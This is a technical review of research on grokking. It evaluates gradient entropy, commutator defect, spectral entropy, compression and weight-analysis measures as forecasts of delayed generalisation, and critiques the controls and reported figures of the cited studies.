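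This method shows that a successful intervention need not provide a diagnostic. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob report that the singular values were very uneven throughout ordinary training. Removing the unevenness sped up generalisation, but measuring it would not have shown when the network generalised. Their procedure also switches the method off once validation accuracy is high enough, so it relies on the kind of test that a diagnostic is meant to replace.

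### Suppressing and amplifying the commutator defect

Xu used interventions to test a proposed diagnostic, the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of training on two batches depends on their order. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu first trained ordinary networks and identified the few directions in which their weights had mostly moved. These directions form the learned subspace. Xu then trained networks from the same initial weights under five conditions:

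- **Baseline:** ordinary training.
- **Kick:** one large push along the direction of the defect.
- **Noise:** repeated random pushes at right angles to the gradient.
- **Projection:** removal of the part of each gradient outside the learned subspace.
- **Penalty:** an added cost that discourages that part without removing it.

The kick and the noise were meant to amplify the defect, while the projection and the penalty were meant to suppress it. The table gives the approximate number of steps to generalisation where Xu reports it. The arithmetic results come from Xu's earlier study.

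| Condition | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | generalised | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| Kick | no effect | did not generalise | 1,500 |
| Noise | no effect | 8,500 | about 40% faster |
| Projection | did not generalise | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Penalty | did not generalise | did not generalise | delayed |

Suppression delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. However, the Dyck networks still generalised under both kinds of suppression, and the SCAN network generalised under projection. Xu's conclusion that movement outside the learned subspace is necessary for generalisation on every task is therefore too strong.

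Amplification had no effect on modular arithmetic, even though the defect rose before generalisation in all 12 of Xu's successful arithmetic runs at the standard learning rate. On this task, a measure can apparently give early warning of generalisation even if increasing it does not speed generalisation up.

The reported effect sizes for SCAN don't match the step counts. Xu states that noise made generalisation about 32% faster than the fastest baseline and that projection made it about 2.3 times slower. But the fastest baseline took 9,500 steps, so the run with noise, at 8,500 steps, was only 11% faster, and the run with projection, at 28,500, was 3 times slower. Both published figures fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps, which might be the average of the baseline runs or a baseline run from the same starting point.

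The speed-up on SCAN is doubtful for another reason. Elsewhere in the study, Xu lists three ordinary runs with the same learning rate and weight decay that generalised after 6,500, 7,000 and 7,200 steps, all faster than the supposedly accelerated run. The evidence for suppression is stronger, because 28,500 steps is well beyond any of these baselines.

On Dyck, the projection run took 4,500 steps, which is within the range for ordinary runs from different initial weights, the slowest of which took 7,500. The 2,900-step run is a fairer comparison because it started from the same weights as the projection run, but ruling out chance would take several such matched pairs.

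### Step size, noise and weight decay

Each of these interventions changes more than the part of the gradient it targets, so the speed-ups and delays could have more ordinary causes.

One effect of amplifying the steady part of the gradient is a larger step in that direction. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size. In the Grokfast example, the entry's steady part is about 10% of its typical size before amplification and about 51% afterwards, so the weight moves about five times as far per step in the steady direction. This resembles raising the learning rate for directions in which the gradient is consistent. Xu reports that the time to generalise on modular arithmetic is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a change of this size could greatly affect how soon the network generalises.

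A fair comparison would use the best learning rate for each method and record how far the weights move. Another useful control would rescale each altered gradient to its original length. For Xu's projection, the control could remove a randomly chosen part of the gradient with the same length as the part outside the learned subspace. If removing this random part delayed generalisation just as much, the delay would have little to do with the subspace.

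The noise condition in Xu's amplification experiments is almost the same as adding ordinary noise, because almost any random push in a network with 150,000 parameters is nearly at right angles to the gradient. A speed-up on Dyck could therefore come from noise in general. Adding equally strong noise only within the learned subspace would be a useful comparison. Reporting the defect under every condition would also show whether the interventions changed it as intended.

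The hardest factor to separate is weight decay, because its effect depends on the size of the gradient it competes with. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones. Its final weight on the useful feature, as a share of the ideal, is

1 − λ/(εq)

or zero if this is negative. Here λ is the weight decay, ε is the strength of the feature, and q depends mainly on the amount of data. If ε is 0.01 and q is 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves 90% of the ideal and 0.001 leaves nothing.

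In this model, multiplying the whole loss gradient by ten has the same effect on the final result as dividing weight decay by ten. Scaling the gradient could therefore turn a complete failure into a success without targeting any particular part of it. Gning and Dohmatob also show that grokking can occur without weight decay, so weaker relative weight decay can't explain every speed-up.

Xu's projection may shift the balance in the opposite direction. If it applies only to the gradient, weight decay still shrinks the weights outside the learned subspace, and no gradient counteracts it. At the SCAN settings, those weights would shrink by about 63% over 10,000 steps. Applying the projection to the weight decay as well would test whether this shrinkage caused the delay.

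Studies of altered gradients need to search over weight decay for both the altered and the ordinary runs, because the best value can differ between them. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a very small network learning addition modulo 10 generalised in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% at 0.1 and in none at 1.0. An intervention that strengthens the effective weight decay could therefore help or hurt, depending on the starting value. Manir and Rupa found that an apparent 2.2-fold difference in delay between transformers and simpler networks shrank to 1.1-fold after they corrected the training settings.

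Howe provides a good model for a further control, which tests whether weight size explains the results. Howe added a loss term that encourages a network to represent sums with the same answer in similar ways, but the term also made the weights two to three times larger overall. Howe therefore recorded weight size throughout each run and forced an ordinary network's weights to match it. None of the 15 ordinary networks generalised, compared with 22 of the 30 trained with the extra term. Howe also grouped the sums at random without changing the term's form or strength, and none of those 20 networks generalised.

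Both controls would work for altered gradients. Researchers could record the size of the weights during a Grokfast run and impose it on ordinary training, or replace the slow average with a shuffled copy of the same length. The first control seems especially important because Howe also found that holding the weights at a smaller size made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times sooner than the baseline. A gradient method could therefore produce a large speed-up just because it happened to keep the weights small.

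## Comparisons with other measures and cases of failure

A gradient measure that changes before or during generalisation is worth calculating only if it provides information that simpler measures don't. The most obvious alternative is the loss or accuracy on held-out examples, which measures generalisation directly. Other alternatives use the training loss, the weights, or the network's internal representations (the intermediate values it calculates before producing an output).

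### Data and cost

| Measure | Data needed | Work per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss or accuracy | Labelled held-out examples | One forward pass, which calculates outputs without gradients |
| Weight norm | None | One pass over the weights |
| Oscillations in the training loss | The training log | Almost none |
| Compressed size of the network | Training examples | Many rounds of compressing the weights and checking the loss |
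| Class separation (ILDR) | Labelled held-out examples | One forward pass and many distance calculations |
| Spectral entropy of representations | Training inputs | One forward pass and the eigenvalues of one matrix |
| Absolute gradient entropy (AGE) | Training examples | One pass over a gradient that training already produces |
| Commutator defect | Training examples | 20 forward-backward passes for a median of five |

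Held-out testing takes little computation compared with most gradient measures. Calculating a gradient takes roughly three times as much computation as calculating the outputs alone, so testing 1,500 held-out examples takes about as much as one training step on a batch of 512. Doing this every 100 steps adds about 1% to the computation, compared with about 20% for the commutator defect, which Xu found to rise before grokking. A gradient measure therefore needs a different advantage, either working without labelled held-out data or giving an earlier warning.

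A diagnostic meant to give earlier warning of generalisation should be compared with the held-out loss as well as with test accuracy. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, observed that in grokking runs the held-out loss first falls, then rises, and then drops quickly as the network generalises. The turn from rising to falling could itself be a warning. A lead time measured to the point where test accuracy reaches 95% or 99% doesn't show whether the diagnostic gave its signal before that turn.

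### The training loss and the weight norm

Notsawo and colleagues tested whether the training loss alone could predict later generalisation. They trained small transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps, and compared this with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. In one of their example runs, the network had fitted its training set before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so a correct forecast at step 400 would have preceded generalisation by about 6,600 steps.

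The evidence that early oscillations can forecast grokking is fairly weak. It consists mainly of a visual similarity between a chart of early oscillation and a chart of final accuracy, with no score on held-out runs. To be useful, the oscillations would also have to predict better than the learning rate and weight decay, which are known before training starts. Notsawo and colleagues count every network that generalised as grokking, even if it did so without a delay, so strong oscillations might only indicate settings that make the task easy.

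Their work also uses the fact that a small step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. A fall of 0.0004 at a learning rate of 0.01 therefore implies a squared length of about 0.04. This means the training log already contains much of the information in the gradient's length, which is probably the main influence on AGE in a large network. Weight decay, random batches and optimisers such as Adam make the relationship less exact, but researchers proposing AGE as a diagnostic still need to compare it with the loss curve.

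The weight norm takes almost as little compute, but it often changes too late. *ILDR* reports that, in eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the network reached 95% held-out accuracy an average of 450 steps before the norm fell to 75% of its step-3,000 value.

In a collection of 466 grokking runs, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that an alarm based on the weight norm gave useful warnings on ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero on runs in which an intervention controlled the norm. A forecast that combined several features had a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out ordinary runs, but it also failed when the training procedure changed. The intervention disrupted the same features that had helped the forecast avoid false alarms.

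Another of Howe's measures used no labels and at first seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to be mostly detecting which networks had received an intervention. A gradient measure could easily fail in the same way, because batch size, clipping and weight decay all affect gradients directly.

Xu's measure of recent weight changes separated successes from failures much better, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a closely related measure. The second measure shrank in all 12 runs that grokked and in only one of 24 controls, but it has the same weakness when used as a forecast, because calculating the shrinkage requires a value from after grokking. The two accounts of the exception conflict. The 2026 paper identifies it as a run on an operation that does not generalise, while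 Xu describes a network trained without weight decay that eventually grokked.

### Compressing the network

A network that has found a rule should need a shorter description than one that has stored its training examples separately. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimate the length of this description from the weights:

1. Replace each layer's weight matrix with a simpler approximation if this saves space.
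2. Round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a fixed amount.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the file size.

A search repeats these steps with different levels of approximation and rounding and keeps the smallest file that passes the check. The first two steps matter because most of the detail in the weights is random noise, which does not compress. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 to the original weights, the file size barely changed during training.

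One study trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random initialisations for each operation. In networks trained with weight decay or the study's own stronger form of regularisation, the compressed size of the network rose during memorisation and fell as test accuracy improved. Without regularisation, the compressed size stayed large and the networks never generalised.

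This is better evidence than the AGE curves, because the comparison includes networks that fitted the training set but failed to generalise. But the two groups also differed in regularisation, which makes weights easier to compress, especially with DeMoss and colleagues' own method, which directly penalises complicated weight matrices. Regularised networks trained on random labels would be a more informative control. DeMoss and colleagues also make no forecasts and don't report lead time or how much compute the measure needs.

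Compressed size has one advantage over the gradient measures, which is a direct connection to a bound on test error. With n training examples and a network whose shortest description has length K, the bound is approximately

test error ≤ training error + √(K / 2n)

The addition networks had about 2,550 training examples. For the bound to be useful, a network with about 200,000 parameters in its main layers would have to compress to less than about a kilobyte. None did, and DeMoss and colleagues acknowledge that all their bounds are too loose to guarantee anything. The compressed size can therefore track generalisation in these runs without proving that a network will generalise.

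### Separation between classes

*ILDR* is named after its measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It uses the representations of held-out examples just before the network's final layer:

ILDR = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own class centre

In modular addition, a class is the set of pairs with the same answer. If the average squared distance is 8 between class centres and 2 between examples and their own centres, ILDR is 4. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

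In the eight multiplication runs, the alarm came an average of 950 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. The lead was consistent across these runs but depended on the size of the training set. The alarm came 500 steps late when 40% of the table was available for training, and at the same time as generalisation when 50% was available, though each of these settings was run only once.

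The biggest omission is a comparison with held-out loss or accuracy, which a researcher can calculate from the same forward pass. In a separate test with five runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was between 32% and 37% in three runs, 7% in one and 99% in another. Chance accuracy is about 1%, so an alarm based on accuracy alone might have gone off at about the same time in most of these runs. It would also have been faster, because the distance calculations make one ILDR measurement take as long as 25 to 41 training steps, depending on which of the paper's timings is right.

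*ILDR* also compares its measure with a running average of the gradient, one of the few direct tests of a gradient signal against another measure. The gradient signal triggered an average of 1,862 steps after generalisation (standard deviation 3,532). In three of the eight runs it triggered at step 3,100, the first measurement after the baseline, which looks more like noise than a warning.

That result is evidence against this alarm, but it is a poor test of gradient agreement. The alarm triggers when the average falls by half, whereas the average is expected to grow when generalisation begins.

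On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, all the signals came well before generalisation. ILDR triggered at step 5,400, the weight norm at 7,600 and the gradient average at 7,700, while the network generalised at step 20,200. The text describes a gap of roughly 7,000 steps between ILDR and the other two, apparently because it treats their lead times as step numbers. The actual gap was about 2,200 steps, measured in a single run.

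None of these comparisons includes networks that trained normally but failed to generalise, so the false-alarm rates of all three signals are unknown.

### Spectral entropy of representations

Labelled held-out data are not necessary for the measure in Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They pass 512 training inputs through the network, record the representations before the final layer, and calculate how the variation between them is spread over different directions. If direction k accounts for a share pₖ of the variation and there are d directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

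H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d

H is 1 when the variation is spread evenly across all directions and 0 when it all lies along one. Truong and colleagues' transformer has 128 directions. At the start of training, H was about 0.78, equivalent to an even spread over 44 directions. By the time the network generalised, H had fallen to an average of 0.609, equivalent to an even spread over about 19. They report that measuring H adds less than 1% to training time.

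The paper describes 0.609 as a critical threshold that H crosses before generalisation in all ten runs. But 0.609 is the average value of H at the moment of generalisation, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since H declined steadily, the run at 0.654 must have generalised before H reached 0.609. The reported average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which is triggered when H drops by more than 0.05 over five measurements. This rule gave a warning in all ten addition runs but in only five of ten permutation runs, where the average H at generalisation was also higher, at 0.655.

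Truong and colleagues also predict the remaining training time from how far H is above the threshold:

remaining steps = C × (H − 0.609)^1.65

where C is a fitted constant. They give the average error as 4.1%, which sounds much better than the fit's R² of 0.543. The two figures answer different questions. R² covers measurements throughout training, where individual predictions had a 95% range of about ±6,000 steps in runs that took 14,360 steps on average. The 4.1% is the error just before generalisation, as a share of the whole run. At that point, simply predicting that the network will generalise now would be wrong by at most 200 steps, the stated interval between measurements, or about 1.4%.

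The paper does test the formula on unseen data, by fitting it to nine runs and predicting the tenth. It reports the error just before generalisation as 3.2% in one place and 4.1% in another. The advertised warning of about 12,000 steps is counted from when the prediction first came within 20% of the correct answer, which a researcher watching a live run could not know. All ten runs generalised, so the test could not measure false alarms.

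H seems to be more informative than the simplest alternatives. In a comparison of seven predictors, its distance from the threshold had an R² of 0.507, compared with 0.074 for the weight norm. The comparison leaves out elapsed training time, which could explain the result if H declined at the same rate in every run. But in five further runs with the same settings, a straight line based on elapsed time would account for only about 12% of the variation in remaining steps (calculated from the published generalisation times). None of the seven predictors uses gradients, so it is unknown how H compares with AGE or coherence.

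To test whether the fall in H matters, Truong and colleagues replaced 10% of each example's representation with another example's during training. This kept H higher and delayed generalisation from an average of 14,360 steps to 19,420. In a second version, they also rescaled the weights to match the norm in ordinary training, and 28 of 30 networks generalised, after an average of 22,664 steps.

Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy, not the weight norm, is the main driver of generalisation. The experiment rules out a change in the norm as the reason for the delay, but mixing also gives the final layer part of another example with a different answer, which could slow learning regardless of any change in H. They acknowledge that they haven't eliminated such side effects. Matching the norm also added more than 3,000 steps to the delay, so rescaling the weights probably has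 a separate effect, which could be measured by rescaling without mixing.

Their clearest counterexample is a simpler network trained on addition modulo 41. It fitted the training set, and the spectral entropy H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong later showed that networks of this general kind can learn modular addition with other settings, so this case is a false alarm and shows that low spectral entropy does not guarantee generalisation.

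Truong's later study gives another reason not to reuse a threshold. Truong compared two networks whose embeddings (the weights that represent the input numbers) had almost the same effective rank at the transition, 46 and 48. With more training, the rank stayed at 42 in one network and fell to 12 in the other. In a separate comparison of transformers, 87% of the compression was complete at the transition without a standard normalisation layer, compared with 25% when the layer was added. The value and timing of such a signal can therefore depend on details of the architecture.

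### Collapse after grokking

Most grokking studies end soon after test accuracy rises. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training for about ten million steps and found that networks could lose the ability to generalise while still fitting their training examples perfectly. They call this anti-grokking.

Prakash and Martin's first network had three layers and learned from 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with large initial weights and no weight decay. It fitted the training set within 100,000 steps. Its test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to about 50%. Their second network, a one-layer transformer, learned addition modulo 113. Its average test accuracy rose from 40% to 97% and then fell to 68%. Chance would be 10% for the digits and below 1% for the addition task, so both networks lost a large part of their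 ability to generalise but not all of it, although Prakash and Martin describe both falls as a return to chance.

The collapse is a hard test for any diagnostic that uses only training data, because training accuracy is perfect before and after it. On the digit network, Prakash and Martin tested absolute weight entropy (AWE), the weight norm, the share of inactive neurons, and a measure of how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. These measures followed the earlier phases but gave no clear sign of the collapse. For example, the share of inactive neurons kept rising much as it had before grokking.

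This comparison relies on reading the curves, since Prakash and Martin didn't set an alarm threshold for the four measures. The weight norm was somewhat informative in a variant with smaller initial weights, where it averaged 16.8 while the network generalised and 27.6 during the collapse. But a rising norm isn't a reliable sign of collapse, because Golechha's network generalised while its norm rose into the hundreds.

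Prakash and Martin detected the collapse with WeightWatcher, a program that analyses weight matrices without using any data. Its main signal here is the number of "correlation traps" in each layer:

1. Shuffle all the entries of the weight matrix, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.
2. Multiply the shuffled matrix by its own transpose and calculate the eigenvalues of the result.
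3. Compare them with the range expected for a matrix of random numbers.
4. Count each eigenvalue far above that range as a trap.

Shuffling the weights removes any pattern in their arrangement, so a trap usually means that a few weights have become extremely large. For the first layer of the digit network, Prakash and Martin's theorem implies that a single weight more than about 42 times the typical size is enough to produce a trap. One weight in that layer reached −14.8.

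Neither network showed any traps before the collapse. Afterwards, the first layer of the digit network had an average of 7.5 and the second had one, while the transformer averaged 4.9 per layer. This is good evidence that traps accompany the collapse in these two settings. However, they appeared at about the same time as the accuracy fell, so they did not give early warning.

The traps also appeared when there was little collapse to detect. A weight decay of 0.01 almost prevented the collapse in the digit network, but its first layer still had two traps at the end of training and its second had one. Treating the first trap as a warning would have greatly overstated the problem.

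WeightWatcher's second signal, α, describes how quickly the number of eigenvalues decreases towards the largest ones. According to the theory behind the program, layers work best when α is near 2. During the three phases, the average α was 4.0, 2.9 and 1.1 in the digit network, and 4.1, 2.0 and 3.9 in the transformer. It therefore fell during the digit network's collapse but rose during the transformer's. In the transformer, α was almost the same after the collapse as before grokking, so it couldn't distinguish a network that had not yet generalised from one that had stopped generalising.

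Prakash and Martin did not test AGE or any other gradient measure, so how these would behave during the collapse is unknown. The failure of AWE doesn't show that AGE would also fail, because AGE applies the same formula to gradients instead of weights. Repeating the digit experiment while recording AGE, normalised gradient entropy and coherence would take little compute, since the original run took about 11 hours on one modest graphics card.

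### What the loss gradient leaves out

Measures of the loss gradient share a limit when training uses weight decay. In plain gradient descent with weight decay λ, each step is

θ → θ − ε(∇J + λθ)

and AGE, coherence and the commutator defect usually use only ∇J, so they leave out the changes that come from weight decay.

*ILDR* reports that cutting weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 when the ILDR alarm went off delayed generalisation from an average of 5,567 steps to 16,267. The loss gradient at that moment was the same with either value, so it could not have been used to predict which run would generalise sooner. The size of the delay is a little puzzling because, according to a table caption, the original weight decay was restored after 500 steps.

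If the loss gradient and weight decay balance, the weights stop changing and ∇J = −λθ, so each gradient entry is the matching weight multiplied by −λ. The normalised entropy of the gradient then equals that of the weights, so measuring both gives no extra information. The match is less exact for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before updating the weights.

Adding the weight-decay term to the gradient before calculating a diagnostic would include everything that moves the weights, but it would not show whether they are moving towards a rule that works on new examples.

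A different problem arises when the network fits its training examples almost perfectly. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient depends on how far the network's probability for the correct answer is from 1. Computers often store these probabilities with about seven significant digits. If a network trained on addition modulo 97 scores the correct answer about 21 higher than each of the 96 wrong ones, the wrong answers have a combined probability of less than 0.0000001. The computer can then round the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1, which makes the correct answer's part of the gradient exactly zero.

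*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces rounding errors during training to very low losses together with very large output scores. Preventing these errors allowed networks to grok in settings where they previously had not. Some runs that look like permanent memorisation may therefore be numerical failures, and a gradient measure recorded during them would partly reflect rounding error.

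The same work reports that gradients in grokking tasks align with a direction of "naïve loss minimization", in which the network lowers its loss by making its output scores larger without changing its answers. Larger scores lower the loss on every training example that the network already gets right, including those it has memorised. The per-example gradients could therefore point the same way, and coherence could be high, without any progress on new examples. Removing this direction before measuring coherence would show how much of the agreement it causes.

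Training can continue even when gradients are tiny. Adam rescales gradients, so entries of 0.000001 can produce nearly the same steps as entries of 0.01. AGE could therefore be close to zero while the weights continue to move. Recording the actual weight changes would help to detect this, and calculating gradients at higher precision late in training would help to detect rounding errors.

### Evidence from language models

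Yi and colleagues recorded a form of gradient entropy while training the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The entropy was high and unstable at first, then settled between 3.3 and 4.3 at around step 100,000. In BERT, it settled after about 10,000 steps.

Using gradient entropy to adjust gradient compression reduced training time by up to 16% in models with 2.5 and 12.1 billion parameters. Estimating the entropy from a small sample of gradient entries cut the time needed to measure it by about 94%, which suggests that the measurement need not be too slow for large models.

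Yi and colleagues did not test whether the entropy detects generalisation. They attribute its decline to ordinary features of training, since gradients shrink as a model approaches a good fit and the learning rate usually falls. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Under their formula for normally distributed entries, an entropy of 3.3 to 4.3 implies a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 18, far larger than gradient entries usually are. They may have scaled the gradients or sorted them into bins before computing the entropy.

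Li and colleagues address generalisation in their work on grokking in language-model pretraining, but their signals don't use gradients. Their model sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The signals measure how similar these routes are for different training texts and how consistent they are from layer to layer. They need only training data and very little computation, but they don't apply to models without experts. Wang and Du's cascade measure used gradients from language models, but it had no sharp change that could mark generalisation.

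Prakash and Martin applied WeightWatcher to two larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both had an unusual number of layers with α below 2, which they consider a sign of overfitting. They suggest this could harm performance in unpredictable ways, but they don't connect those layers to any measured failure. Since α moved in opposite directions during the two collapses in their small networks, a low α is weak evidence of a problem in the large ones.

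Howe provides the most carefully tested forecast in language models, although it predicts when a model will learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, not when it will switch from memorising to generalising. Before a model can do this, some of its attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions) usually learn to attend to the previous word. Howe measured how strongly they did so and used this to forecast when the skill would appear.

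In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starts, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared. The order of the alarms had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the order in which the networks learned the skill. A threshold on the training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps. A measure that changes only when the skill is already appearing is therefore not a useful forecast, even if its correlation is high.

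Howe also fixed the rule before testing it on new settings. The rule predicted the time within the stated range in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in these tests, which included runs that Howe had designed so that the skill could not develop.

The rule failed in a language where looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, giving a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn the skill. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying. A gradient measure could have the same problem, because gradients from different examples can agree for reasons unrelated to the ability being predicted.

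In published checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families of language models, the attention signal again appeared before the skill. Researchers can't use these checkpoints to test forecasts for individual runs, because there is usually only one run per configuration. Howe has released the small-model runs and the testing code as a benchmark. Researchers could use it to compare gradient measures with the attention signal and the training loss, though they would need to repeat the training where the necessary gradients are missing.
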